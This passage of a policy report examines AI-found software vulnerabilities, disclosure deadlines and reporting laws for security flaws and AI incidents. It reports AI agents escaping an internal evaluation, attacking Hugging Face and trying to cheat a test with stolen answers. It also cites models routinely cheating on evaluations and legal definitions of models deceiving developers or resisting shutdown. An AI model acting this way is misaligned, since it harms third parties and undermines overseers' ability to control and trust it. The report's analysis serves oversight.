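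A second complaint was about who had access to the model. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes critics' concern that 40 to 50 organisations could see their weaknesses before everyone else. *Policy Pulse* also reported Madhavi Singh's argument in ProMarket that the arrangement might break US antitrust law. Some of the benefit does reach organisations outside the programme. A hospital running Windows gets Microsoft's fixes, for example, but if it also uses specialised software from a company outside the programme, it gets no fixes for that software until someone examines it.

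In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. In October, Anthropic said it would move existing members into one tier of a larger programme to which security teams can apply. Wider access reduces the original partners' head start, but it also lets far more organisations find flaws in software they did not write.

### How quickly does a fix become an attack?

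Attackers study patches for clues to the flaw, and Silvanovich now treats the time between a patch and a working attack as zero, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model. This is an experienced team's judgement, presented without measurements of real attacks. Even if most attackers took longer, a few working that quickly would be enough to endanger exposed systems.

Evidence about how well models write exploits gives the judgement some support. In the Firefox work, Ben Asher and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build attacks using the flaws it had already found. They ran the test several hundred times and spent about $4,000, but the model turned a flaw into an exploit in only two cases. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal defences.

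Claude Mythos Preview did far better soon afterwards. It produced a working exploit on the first attempt more than 83% of the time, according to The Next Web, which cited Anthropic's disclosures. The two tests used different targets, so the figures do not show how much better one model is than the other. Neither test measured how long an attacker would take to write an exploit starting from a newly published patch. Still, the results make it hard to assume that writing the exploit will delay an attacker for weeks.

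Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched is also less reliable, because different people using similar models find the same flaws. *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's October 2026 account of its programme to help open-source projects, describes one case. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Another security company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that such rediscovery is becoming more common, but gives no rate.

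The rate at which attackers independently find the same flaw matters a great deal for deadlines. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker finds a particular flaw. The chance that one has found it is about 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90 days. At that rate, a shorter deadline prevents many hidden attacks if it makes the maintainer finish the fix sooner. If the maintainer cannot finish sooner, publication on day 30 reveals the flaw to every attacker before it is fixed.

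A maker can protect users before a full patch is ready, for instance by temporarily switching off the vulnerable part of a program. In the PHP case, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections ahead of disclosure while PHP's maintainers led work on the fix. Such preparation requires telling more people in advance, which increases the risk of a leak.

### Three policies for the same problem

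Anthropic and Google both changed their disclosure rules in November 2026. On 13 November, Google's Project Zero replaced the 90+30 schedule set out in the previous section with a simpler one called "Full X". It now publishes each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. On 16 November, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's policy dates from 2025 and sets no fixed deadline.

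| | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | Google Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default deadline | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high flaws, 45 for others | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | None |
| Wait between patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days | None | None specified |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days | Google's separate application security policy | May publish without consent |
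| More time for the maintainer | 14 days on request | 14 days on request | Rare exceptions | No fixed limit |

If a finder reported a critical flaw in March 2027 and the maintainer patched it on day 20, Anthropic would normally publish the full technical details on about day 50, and Project Zero on day 60. OpenAI would usually wait for the maintainer's consent. If the flaw were still unpatched on day 30, Anthropic could publish then unless it granted an extension, while Project Zero would wait another month. By 2028, Project Zero would publish on day 30 in both cases.

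The companies disagree about what a delay after the patch achieves. Anthropic wants to give users time to install the fix before a full explanation is available. Silvanovich thinks this "soak time" creates a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can already read the patch. The extra month probably still hinders attackers who lack a good model or don't know how to use one, but it will become less useful as the number of such attackers falls.

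Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about severity. Anthropic gives less serious flaws more time and generally defers to the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gains 15 days. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm an attack would do, but not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. That is true, but expected harm depends on both, so an overloaded maintainer has good reason to fix the serious flaws first. Project Zero can ignore severity partly because it reports only substantial flaws.

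Google is phasing in its shorter deadlines because software makers warned against a sudden change. They said they might have to fix flaws found by Project Zero before more serious ones found by others, and that some makers might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Both objections would apply even more strongly to a law that imposed one short deadline on every maintainer.

In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI expected, much as the others did, that its models would find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. It reached the opposite conclusion and left its disclosure timelines open. It allows itself to publish without the maintainer's consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the maintainer does not respond or act diligently, or if the law requires disclosure. It may also share a flaw with government bodies such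 as CISA without the maintainer's consent. This flexibility helps maintainers with difficult repairs, but it leaves users with no date by which they can expect to learn of the danger and outsiders with no deadline for checking OpenAI's conduct.

The two AI developers also try to keep bad reports away from maintainers. At OpenAI, a security engineer reviews every report of a flaw found by an automated system. Anthropic labels reports that come from AI, includes a draft patch where it can, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. If a maintainer does not respond, Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator after 15 days under the new policy, down from 30. Neither company commits to telling a government about every serious flaw.

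Anthropic's new deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically examines open-source projects whose maintainers apply for it. This exception protects maintainers from deadlines on false reports. However, the findings a company can produce fastest therefore have no publication date, and a company could avoid a deadline by leaving findings unreviewed.

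Big Sleep, Google's AI vulnerability finder, is a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. Willis included it in the July 2025 trial of early public notices, when the 90+30 rule still applied. Silvanovich did not mention Big Sleep when announcing Project Zero's shorter 2026 deadlines, so those deadlines may not cover everything that Google's models find.

### The deadlines that passed

A published deadline puts pressure on maintainers only if they expect the finder to keep to it. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026), Garrity counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard had shown the same 27 fixed flaws since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. Garrity works at VulnCheck, which has a commercial interest in getting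 vulnerability details early.

Garrity also found the policy hard to follow. In one sentence, Anthropic promised details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was first. In another, it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". The two are consistent if the first refers to an outline and the second to a complete explanation, but the policy does not define the difference. The version for 2027 keeps both sentences with shorter periods.

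Anthropic's backlog now looks worse than Garrity estimated. He calculated that sending all the candidates to maintainers would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first 60 days or so. At the average pace between May and November, sending the candidates not yet reported would take more than four years. Both figures are too high, since many candidates will turn out to be false or duplicates. But the backlog is growing, and it is reasonable for Garrity to worry that other people will find many of the same flaws first.

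Anthropic has fixed some of the smaller problems he raised. For example, the dashboard had omitted the one numbered flaw from the original Glasswing announcement, but it listed that flaw by November. Anthropic came closest to addressing the missed deadlines in its announcement of 16 November, which did not mention VulnCheck. It acknowledged that it had not published some high and critical flaws whose 90 days had run out. It gave those maintainers another 30 days and said it would publish the reports on its dashboard starting on 1 January 2027.

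Holding back may well have been right in individual cases, because publishing an unfixed flaw in a volunteer's project can expose everyone who uses it, and Anthropic's policy allows for exceptions. But Anthropic did not say how many flaws were overdue or why each one was late, so outsiders cannot tell whether it carefully decided to extend the deadlines or failed to track them.

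## Which software security laws already require reports?

Anthropic set its own disclosure deadlines, so it could let them pass. Software security laws also set deadlines, some as short as 24 hours, but these laws mainly bind companies that make a product or suffer an attack.

Suppose a developer's model finds a serious flaw in an open-source library that reads image files, and an employee confirms it. The flaw lets an attacker take over a device that opens a specially made image. Two volunteers maintain the library. A phone maker builds it into its phones, and a hospital runs it on a server that receives scans. As far as anyone knows, no attacker has used the flaw.

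### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market and that can connect to a device or network. A manufacturer is anyone who develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. Medical devices and cars are among the exceptions because they have their own safety rules. Websites and cloud services are covered only if they form part of a product.

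The phone maker is therefore a manufacturer. The hospital isn't, and neither are the volunteers, provided they don't make money from the library. Accepting donations doesn't make them manufacturers if they aren't seeking a profit. The AI developer is a manufacturer if it supplies a product such as a desktop app in the EU, but its reporting duty covers only that product.

One of the two kinds of event that trigger a report is an actively exploited vulnerability, which the Act defines as one with "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes these as flaws that attackers are currently exploiting. The Act's definition is wider and includes flaws exploited in attacks that have ended.

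The other trigger is a severe incident affecting a product's security. For example, an attacker might insert malicious code into a manufacturer's update channel. The manufacturer must report this even if no customer has installed the code yet, because the incident only has to be capable of causing harm.

| Report | Actively exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware, listing the EU countries where the product is available, if known | Within 24 hours, adding whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious or unlawful act |
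| Notification | Within 72 hours, with the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do | Within 72 hours, with a first assessment and what users can do |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround, with the severity, the impact and anything known about the attacker | Within a month of the notification, with the likely cause and the measures taken |

Suppose the phone maker learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using the image flaw against its phones. It must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it has a patch on day 20, the final report is due by day 34. If it never produces a fix or workaround, the final report is never due, although the authorities can ask for updates. The phone maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

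The duty to report depends on what the manufacturer knows. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a customer complaint or a news story can start the reporting period, and that the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. But manufacturers do not have to search their old products for exploited flaws, so one that monitors its products less may have less to report. From 11 December 2027, the Act will partly correct this by requiring regular security tests of the products it fully covers.

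### One platform and little evidence so far

ENISA opened a single reporting website on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. A manufacturer chooses the national incident response team to receive its report, usually the one in the country where it makes its security decisions. ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time, and the national team forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The team can delay forwarding for security reasons, for instance while a coordinated disclosure is under way. A delay reduces the number of people who know about an unfixed flaw, but it does not remove the fear that governments will misuse the reports they receive.

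In the first version of the website, staff had to type every notification into a web form because companies could not connect their own systems to the platform. A manufacturer that picked the wrong national team might have to file again. Markovic also reported that ENISA had left voluntary reports for a later phase, so finders could not yet use the platform, though they could still write to a national team directly.

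ENISA does not appear to have published how many reports it received in the first months. Its first analysis of trends and the European Commission's assessment of how well the platform works are both due by September 2028. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the duty has brought in reports that the authorities would otherwise have missed.

The maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. However, only the reporting article and some rules on product assessors apply early. The article on fines applies from 11 December 2027, with the rest of the Act. On a plain reading, no fine under the Act therefore applies to the reporting duty for its first 15 months.

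Open-source stewards also have until 11 December 2027. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. It will have to report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in developing the software, but it cannot be fined under the Act. Two volunteers who support the image library with no organisation behind them are not stewards, so they would not have to report a flaw even during an attack.

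### A duty that does not wait for an attack

A less noticed part of the European Union's Act comes much closer to a minimum disclosure requirement for those who find flaws. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that identifies a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source component, must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, even if no one has exploited the flaw. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too. Importers and distributors will also have to tell a manufacturer about any flaw they become aware of in a product they supply.

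If the phone maker found the image flaw itself, it would have to tell the two volunteers. The AI developer might also have to tell them if its desktop app contained the image library, because it would then be a manufacturer that had identified a flaw in one of its components. The wording has no exception for flaws that a company's model finds while searching for something else. Apps commonly include a lot of open-source code, so this duty could apply to a fair number of the flaws that AI developers find.

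It would still be an inconsistent minimum, because whether the developer had to report would depend on whether its own app contained the library, which has little to do with the danger to everyone else. A developer that offered its model only through a stand-alone website would probably be exempt. So would one whose app went on sale before December 2027, until it made a substantial change to the app.

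The Act also sets no deadline in hours or days. It requires the report "upon identifying" the flaw, and a company could argue that it has not identified a flaw until a person confirms it. On that reading, Anthropic's unreviewed candidates would not yet count as identified.

Once a security update is available, the Act will also require manufacturers to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do. They may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. The requirement will end most of the "silent fixes" that CISA and its partners discourage. The public will get information about unexploited flaws too, but only after the manufacturer has learned of them and fixed them.

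### Laws for the victims of attacks

Under most other reporting laws, an incident triggers the duty to report. NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and banking. If one of them suffers a significant incident, it must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. Even before an incident occurs, an organisation may have to tell its customers how to protect themselves from a significant threat.

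NIS2 requires each EU member state to name a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure, so anyone who finds a vulnerability should have someone to report it to in every EU country. It doesn't require finders to report to the coordinator. Because NIS2 is a directive, it depends on national laws, and some countries are late in adopting them. *Policy Pulse* reported that the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court in July 2026, nearly 21 months after the deadline for adopting those laws in full.

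Congress passed the US counterpart, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022, but its reporting duties will not take effect until CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

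Once the rule applies, covered organisations will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Until then, as Mascellino notes, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect their reports from disclosure.

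A 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires publicly traded companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident to the public within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies can leave out technical details that would hinder their response. The rule informs investors about attacks on the companies they own. It does not require a publicly traded AI developer to report a flaw it finds in someone else's software library, because finding the flaw is not an incident at the developer.

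### The catalogue of exploited flaws

In 2021 the US agency CISA began a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The first directive that came with it required federal agencies to patch the listed flaws within set periods and report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that were late (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*).

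In June 2026 CISA (2026) updated these rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone the rest. According to Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules*, an agency must consider whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. The shortest deadline is three days, according to *Policy Pulse*.

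Adding a flaw to the catalogue can therefore make many people act at once. CISA has also opened a public form where researchers and companies can nominate flaws. But nominations are voluntary, and the form is for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so the image flaw would not qualify. Agencies might still have to patch it once it became public, because the other three tests could put it near the top of their lists, but the directive doesn't require anyone outside government to reveal it.

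### Who must report the image flaw?

The table applies each law to the image flaw while nobody is known to have exploited it.

| Law | The developer whose model found it | The two volunteers | An organisation using the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaws and severe incidents | No | No | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, flaws in components, from 11 December 2027 | Only if its own product contains the library | No | The phone maker must tell the volunteers if it identifies the flaw |
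| NIS2 | No | No | No report to the authorities, though it may have to warn its own customers |
| CIRCIA, once the final rule applies | No | No | No |
| SEC incident rule | No | No | No |
| Directive 26-04 | No | No | No, though a federal agency may have to patch once it knows |

Suppose the developer says nothing, and an attacker finds the same flaw four months later. The phone maker must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are breaking into its phones. The hospital has the same deadline if the attack on its server is significant and its country has put NIS2 into law. A listed company must tell investors if the attack is material, and CISA can add the flaw to its catalogue.

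Even then, none of the incident rules requires the developer to report, although it has had a full description of the flaw for four months. A message to the volunteers might have prevented the attack that everyone else would be reporting, but before December 2027 no law in the table requires anyone to send one.

### Did lawmakers mean to leave finders out?

In the US, neither CIRCIA nor the SEC's rule requires reports of flaws that nobody has used, apparently because the aims behind them didn't call for such reports. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces CIRCIA to two major attacks. In one, hackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. In the other, ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. The government had relied on victims to come forward and wanted a clearer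 picture of threats to US networks. The SEC wanted to inform investors.

In Europe, the choice was at least partly deliberate. The European Union's lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act that flaws discovered through good-faith testing "should not be subject to mandatory notification". The sentence appears in a passage about manufacturers, so it most directly spares a phone maker from notifying the authorities about flaws its own testers find. Anyone, including outsiders, will be able to report a flaw voluntarily to a national team or ENISA, which must keep the information confidential. Reporting alone will not increase the person's liability.

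The preamble shows what worried the lawmakers, though it does not directly explain the exemption. They wanted manufacturers to be able to diagnose and repair a flaw before anyone else learned the details. They noted that researchers in some member states risk prosecution or lawsuits for their work, and encouraged governments to protect them. A compulsory rule might have forced some researchers to report themselves. Lawmakers also noted that flaws can sell for high prices on the black market, and supported programmes that pay researchers to report them instead.

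The last two concerns apply much more to an individual researcher than to a company that has confirmed thousands of flaws and employs lawyers. The concern about secrecy is stronger for such a company because it knows of so many unfixed flaws, but it is a weak argument against telling the maintainer. EU lawmakers accepted this when they required manufacturers to report flaws in components directly to the people who maintain them.

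The EU settled on the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules in 2024, before AI models were finding thousands of software flaws. The Commission's first full evaluation of the Act is not due until 11 December 2030.

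## What do AI laws and pending bills require?

Unlike most software security laws, AI laws apply directly to the company whose model found the image flaw. California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", and the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. Most of these duties begin only after a model has caused harm.

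### Four laws compared

The three state laws are similar because New York and Illinois adopted most of California's definitions. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

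In all three states, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. It presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The details of reporting are in a Code of Practice from 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

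| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer whose model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Any frontier developer | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
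| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
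| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Same | Same | Under the Code, also the victims, the chain of events, the response and later a root-cause analysis |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

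The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length, which widens the gap between them. If a developer's staff have good reason on 3 March to believe that an incident has happened, but confirm it only on 12 March, the report would be due by 6 March in New York and Illinois. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 12 March, which would give it until 27 March.

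The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no civil penalty for ignoring it. The penalties are also small, since $1 million is less than one day's revenue even for a company just over the $500 million threshold. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, so a provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

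Reports under the state laws go to people who can do little about the immediate danger. California's officials may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Illinois allows forwarding to a similar list of recipients, and New York allows sharing with other government bodies. None of the three laws requires anyone to notify the victim of an attack or the maintainer of the software the attacker broke into.

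The public will get only anonymised totals from incident reports, which California must publish every year from 1 January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. So it is too early to tell how many reports the first of these laws has produced.

### What is a critical safety incident?

The states use the same definition, which has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.
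2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

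A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

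The first three categories therefore all require actual harm. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it hurt someone. SB 53 uses a wider definition in its whistleblower rules, where damage to property is enough.

The definition also covers ordinary misuse poorly. If criminals direct a model at every step of an attack that causes $2 billion in damage, the attack does not count as one the model carried out without oversight, because a human was supervising it. The model's help does not count as expert help with a weapon either, because the list of weapons does not include cyber weapons. The developer might therefore owe the state no report, even if it knows exactly how the criminals used its model.

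A narrow definition keeps the number of reports low, and developers can usually tell whether an incident meets it. But as Arnold and Llerena point out, the government would learn of a disaster that killed 50 people even if the developer didn't report it. California's stated reason for the duty was also to keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks", and a risk is no longer emerging by the time an incident fits one of the first three categories.

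### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, is the best available test of the fourth category. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two models that powered the agents. It called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). CFO Dive quoted OpenAI as saying that it was strengthening containment, monitoring, access controls and evaluation practices.

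Later that month, when much about the breach was still not public, Arnold and Llerena asked how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how OpenAI noticed the breach and how soon it warned Hugging Face. They also asked whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before and what it would change before testing the models again.

Only California's law was in force at the time, but all three states share the same definition, so the analysis applies to each of them. The first three categories are easy to rule out because nobody was physically injured and the financial damage was limited. The fourth requires several conditions to be met at once, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the incident met them all.

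They first consider deception. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating the developer. But the agents may have been using every available means to complete the task, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The wording also requires the model to deceive its developer, so tricking Hugging Face's systems would not be enough.

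The next condition concerns what the evaluation was designed to bring out. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test the agents' hacking ability on specific tasks in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so they consider this condition arguably met. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test is designed to make a model get around security controls. The laws do not specify how closely the behaviour must match what the test was designed to bring out.

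The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Better hacking ability makes an autonomous agent more dangerous, but Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements to a model do the same. They consider a breach with no injuries and limited losses far less severe than the mass harm described in the laws.

One could reasonably argue the opposite, because the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. The dispute is then about whether the breach showed that a disaster on the required scale had become materially more likely. That depends on facts a government would want to learn from a report, such as how strong the test environment was. Arnold and Llerena make the same complaint about the whole definition, that a developer must establish the facts before it knows whether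 it has to report them.

Requiring all the conditions to be met also makes a report much less likely. To use invented figures, suppose a company's lawyer thought there was a 60% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that it would accept the point about the evaluation, and a 30% chance that it would find increased catastrophic risk. If these judgements were independent, the chance that the company had to report would be about 14%. A company in this position could reasonably decide that it had no duty to report.

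OpenAI may have sent California a report anyway. Outsiders could not easily find out, because such reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. A report with only the required content would have contained less information than OpenAI published voluntarily.

Another part of SB 53 might have alerted the state to the breach. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The summary would include the breach only if the developer's assessment covered it. New York and Illinois will require these summaries too. California and Illinois exclude them from the documents their officials may forward to the federal government, whereas New York allows officials to share them. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because the federal government would probably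 take the lead on a serious threat to national security.

The EU's Code of Practice fits the breach better. Its category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and has no threshold of 50 casualties. Signatories, including OpenAI, should send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved, updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market. OpenAI could have argued that this exemption covered the unreleased model, though the argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol.

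Arnold and Llerena would replace the current triggers with a broader one. A developer would report events likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control and theft of a model would count even if nobody had been harmed. They think a broad trigger is acceptable when the report is short, and would keep narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures. Because a broad standard leaves more to the developer's judgement, they also want regulators to have the power to define it more precisely.

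### The federal bills

Members of the House of Representatives put forward four proposals on AI incidents in June and July 2026. The first was a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, then introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Seven weeks after releasing their draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The other proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, is mainly about shutting models down.

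| | Obernolte–Trahan draft | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 4 June | Introduced 25 June | Introduced 23 July |
| Who must report | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that the Commerce Department designates, including companies that substantially modify a model | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
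| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, theft of weights, and some near misses | Critical safety incident, but theft of weights and loss of control count without any injury |
| Deadline | 15 days | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Secretary of Commerce | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |

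The FRONTIER Act keeps the states' four categories but removes the words about death and bodily injury from two of them. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours. The bill also adds cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk, which partly closes the gap in coverage of criminals who direct a model themselves. Its penalties apply to every frontier developer, not just the large ones.

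OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this bill, since agents that escape a sealed environment and attack another company seem to be out of control. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it could still switch off. Adding one sentence to the definition would settle this. The report might contain as little information as reports under state laws, unless the Under Secretary used the power to require more by regulation.

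The bill's 10²⁶ threshold could also become outdated. The Under Secretary may raise it but not lower it, so if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the bill.

The AI Incident Reporting Act has the widest trigger of the three. It covers behaviour that suggests a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators, get around safeguards, resist being shut down or gain access to systems without permission. It excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to bring it out, unless the model is in regular use or the behaviour indicates how it would act in regular use. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified, because the agents gained unauthorised access to a real company's systems.

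A trigger this wide could produce a very large number of reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Read literally, the bill might require a developer to report many such attempts within seven days, even if none caused harm. The bill directs the Commerce Department to minimise duplication and undue burden, so the department could allow developers to combine similar cases. Without such a rule, the Frontier Model Forum's worry that serious reports would get lost among trivial ones looks justified.

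The bill treats near misses more carefully. A developer would have to report a serious incident that was reasonably likely to happen and failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to its own safeguards. For example, it would have to file a report if a thief copied a model's weights but the file turned out to be corrupted. If the developer's own security had blocked the thief, the near-miss rule would not apply, though the bill separately covers attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success.

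The bill also offers developers the strongest protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. Agencies could still act on a report to prevent a danger or enforce the reporting duty, and a company would remain liable for anything that others could prove independently. These protections would make it safer for a company to be honest, but the government could end up knowing in detail about a company's poor security without being able to use that knowledge to order improvements.

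Moran and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous model. According to Politico, it applies to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and generally covers models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power. Grounds for an order include a model's attempts to hide its capabilities or avoid shutdown, loss of control, and conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. These harm thresholds are far lower than the states'. Companies would also have to report certain safety incidents and keep records for investigators, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

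The October Senate bill on liability, from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, does not concern reporting.

### After the elections

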